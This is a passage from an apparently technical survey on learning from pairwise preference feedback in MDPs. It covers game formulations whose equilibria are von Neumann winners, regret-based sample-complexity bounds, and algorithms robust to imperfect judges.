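Wang and colleagues turn the search for a von Neumann winner into a game between two players, each acting in a separate copy of the environment. At the end of an episode, each player receives the probability that the judge prefers its trajectory to the other's. In a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, both policies are von Neumann winners.

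The players must not see each other's copies. In the example, a player who could watch the opponent head for A would respond with C. That response is impossible in the original problem, where a policy sees only its own trajectory. Standard algorithms for games with a shared, visible state may find such responses, so Wang and colleagues restrict each player to policies that use only its own history.

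### When only the final state matters

The game is much easier to solve if the judge compares only the two final states. Each player can then run an algorithm for adversarial MDPs, in which the transitions stay fixed but the rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. The algorithm's regret is how much less total reward it earns than the best fixed policy in hindsight.

In each round, both learners run their current policies and the judge compares the final states. The winner gets a reward of 1 for its last decision, the loser gets 0, and all earlier rewards are 0. For the first learner, the expected reward for a final state is that state's win rate against the second learner's current distribution of final states. This reward changes from round to round, but within a round it depends only on the final state. If the judge compared whole trajectories, the reward would depend on the history,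 and these algorithms would not apply.

Suppose each learner's regret after T rounds is at most R. Let π̄ and π̄′ be the policies that pick one of the learner's T policies at random at the start of an episode. The two regret guarantees give

Σ W(πₜ, πₜ′) ≥ T·max_π W(π, π̄′) − R

Σ [1 − W(πₜ, πₜ′)] ≥ T·[1 − min_π W(π̄, π)] − R.

The left sides add up to T, so the duality gap of π̄ and π̄′ is at most 2R/T. Some rival wins at least half the time against π̄′, so π̄ played against itself has a gap of at most 4R/T.

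Wang and colleagues use an algorithm with regret of order √(S²AH³T) for tabular problems. Setting 4R/T equal to ε gives T = 16S²AH³/ε², which is of order

S²AH³/ε².

With 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 40 million comparisons, ignoring logarithms and the constant in the regret bound. After that many comparisons, no rival policy wins more than 55% of the time.

The exponent of H depends on how one counts states. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition* (2019), which introduced the algorithm, proves regret of order HX√(AT), where X is the total number of states across all steps. If 10 states can occur at each of 5 steps, X is 50 and the same calculation gives 200 million comparisons.

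Better adversarial-MDP algorithms could reduce this number. Zhang proved in *B²OMD* (November 2026) an expected regret bound of order H√(XAT) for large T, which matches the lower bound. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (2026) obtained the same leading term. This bound would cut 200 million comparisons to 4 million. However, Zhang assumes an adversary fixes all rewards in advance. Here, each learner's rewards depend on how the other reacted to earlier comparisons, so the improvement needs a further proof.

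For linear MDPs, Wang and colleagues used a 2023 algorithm with regret of order dH²T^(6/7), which leads to d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ comparisons. With d = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 10²⁸. Newer algorithms, including the one from October 2026 mentioned earlier and the one in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs* (2026), have regret of order √T. If their guarantees extend to an adaptive opponent, the number of comparisons would grow as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε⁷.

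The two learners also have low preference regret. It equals the sum of their shortfalls against a von Neumann winner, by the same identity as for Sparring, so it is at most 2R. But the theorem covers only the average over all rounds, and the learners' latest policies may be poor. If the first learner favours A, the second moves towards C, the first responds with B, and so on.

To avoid storing T policies, a learner can run the random mixture for a while and record how often it takes each action in each state. Choosing actions with those frequencies gives a single policy whose gap is at most 2ε. The proof requires on the order of H²SA/ε² episodes, although the printed lemma omits the factor H². For a game without states, *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the latest policy itself can converge. If some equilibrium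 uses every option, as in the example with A, B and C, the policy's duality gap shrinks geometrically after an initial phase.

### When the whole trajectory matters

For judges who look at the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues adapt optimistic maximum likelihood estimation (OMLE) so that it keeps plausible preference functions as well as transition models. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest guaranteed win rate against any opponent, under whichever surviving model is most favourable to it.
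2. Find the opponent and the surviving model that give this policy its lowest win rate.
3. Run both policies, ask the judge to compare the trajectories, and discard models that no longer fit.

The true model is among the survivors, so the first step predicts a guaranteed win rate of at least 1/2. The second step's prediction is no higher than the policy's true win rate against its worst opponent. The policy's shortfall is therefore at most the difference between the two models' predictions for the pair just played. The eluder argument limits how often this difference can be large. When one exploration policy per player is enough, the number of comparisons is of order

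(d_P·log|P| + d_M·log|M|)/ε²,

where P and M are the classes of transition models and preference functions, and d_P and d_M measure how hard they are to explore. If all four quantities are 10 and ε = 0.1, that is 20,000, ignoring constants.

The first two steps search over all policies with memory and all surviving models, and Wang and colleagues give no efficient way to do this. PbOP, whose benchmark policy is also a von Neumann winner, has the same problem. Even a learner that knew the transitions and preferences would have to solve the game. A linear program can solve it, but it needs a variable for each history and action, which comes to about 337,000 with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps.

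Sometimes the final-state method still works. In the earlier kitchen and hall example, adding the robot's small memory to the state puts everything the judge considers into the final state. This multiplies the number of states by 4 and the bound of order S²AH³/ε² by 16.

### Several imperfect judges

Shi and colleagues study an intermediate case, in which a true reward function exists but the judges depart from it. In each round, M judges independently compare the learner's trajectory with one from a fixed reference policy. Let pₜ be the win probability under the true reward and pₜᵐ the probability with which judge m prefers the learner's trajectory. Each judge has a budget ω for its total deviation:

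Σₜ |pₜᵐ − pₜ| ≤ ω.

The deviations may depend on everything that has happened so far. Regret is still the shortfall in the learner's chance of beating the reference under the true reward.

When transitions are known and returns are linear in d features, their algorithm has regret of order

d√(T/M) + dω.

When the transitions are a linear mixture of d_P known models, the multiplier of ω rises to d + H·d_P. Learning the transitions also adds a term of H√(d_P³T), which extra judges don't reduce.

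They also prove that, ignoring logarithmic factors, no algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of the larger of √(T/M) and ω. The argument for ω uses two actions, one of which beats the reference with probability 1/2 + ω/T and the other with probability 1/2. If the judges always answer by flipping a fair coin, they stay within their budget but reveal nothing, so the learner chooses the worse action half the time on average, for a total regret of ω/2.

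Imperfection therefore has little effect when ω is below about √(T/M), which means an average deviation of at most 1/√(TM) per comparison. With 10,000 rounds and four judges, this limit is half a percentage point. With 100 judges it falls to a tenth of a percentage point, because averaging reduces random errors but not shared bias. If a judge is always off by five percentage points, ω is 500 over 10,000 rounds and grows in proportion to T, so the guarantee no longer implies that average regret shrinks to zero.

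Shi and colleagues use earlier work on corrupted bandits to show that treating imperfect answers as accurate, by using ordinary least squares with standard confidence sets, can lead to regret of order ω√T. For ω = 50 and 10,000 rounds, that is 5,000 instead of 50, ignoring other factors. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons it was very uncertain about, because a biased answer there would change the fit most.

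The algorithm needs an upper bound on ω. Setting this bound to √(T/M) leaves the order of the regret unchanged when transitions are known, but if the true ω exceeds the bound, the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

A cycle may go unnoticed in this protocol. If the reference always produces A in the first example, the judge's answers fit a reward function exactly, with ω = 0, and the learner settles on C. It would choose A if the reference were B, and B if the reference were C. In each case the learner has no regret by this definition, although another trajectory beats its choice.

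### Rewards or a game?

A reward model makes stronger assumptions and gives a stronger guarantee.

| | Reward model | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the judge | Answers depend on differences in return, usually through a known link | Each pair of trajectories has a fixed win probability |
| Guarantee | Expected return within ε of the highest | No rival wins more than 1/2 + ε/2 of the time |
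| Factor 1/α | In most bounds | None |
| Cyclic answers | Result depends on which pairs the judge compares | A random mixture that ties with or beats every rival |
| Polynomial-time methods | Tabular and linear MDPs with additive rewards | The same environments, if only final states matter |

Data collected in advance must also cover more in the game. With a reward model, data that cover the best policy can be enough, as in Ren and Xie's result. *REBEL* (2024) cites proofs that this is insufficient in games, because the learner must also know how the winner would do against every rival. In the example, a dataset that compares only A and C suggests always playing C, because it doesn't show that B beats C.

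Not losing to any rival can be a weak guarantee. If 51% of people slightly prefer one trajectory and 49% strongly prefer another, the von Neumann winner always produces the first. A reward fitted to the pooled answers would favour the same trajectory, so switching to a reward model doesn't solve this. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026), which proves a logarithmic regret bound for the game approach, acknowledges that its objective has axiomatic limitations.

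A learner that can repeat comparisons can check whether it needs the game. For the cycle of A, B and C, it can establish all three majorities with 95% confidence in fewer than 400 comparisons. Failing to find a cycle is not strong evidence that the game is unnecessary, because a large environment has too many triples of trajectories to test them all.
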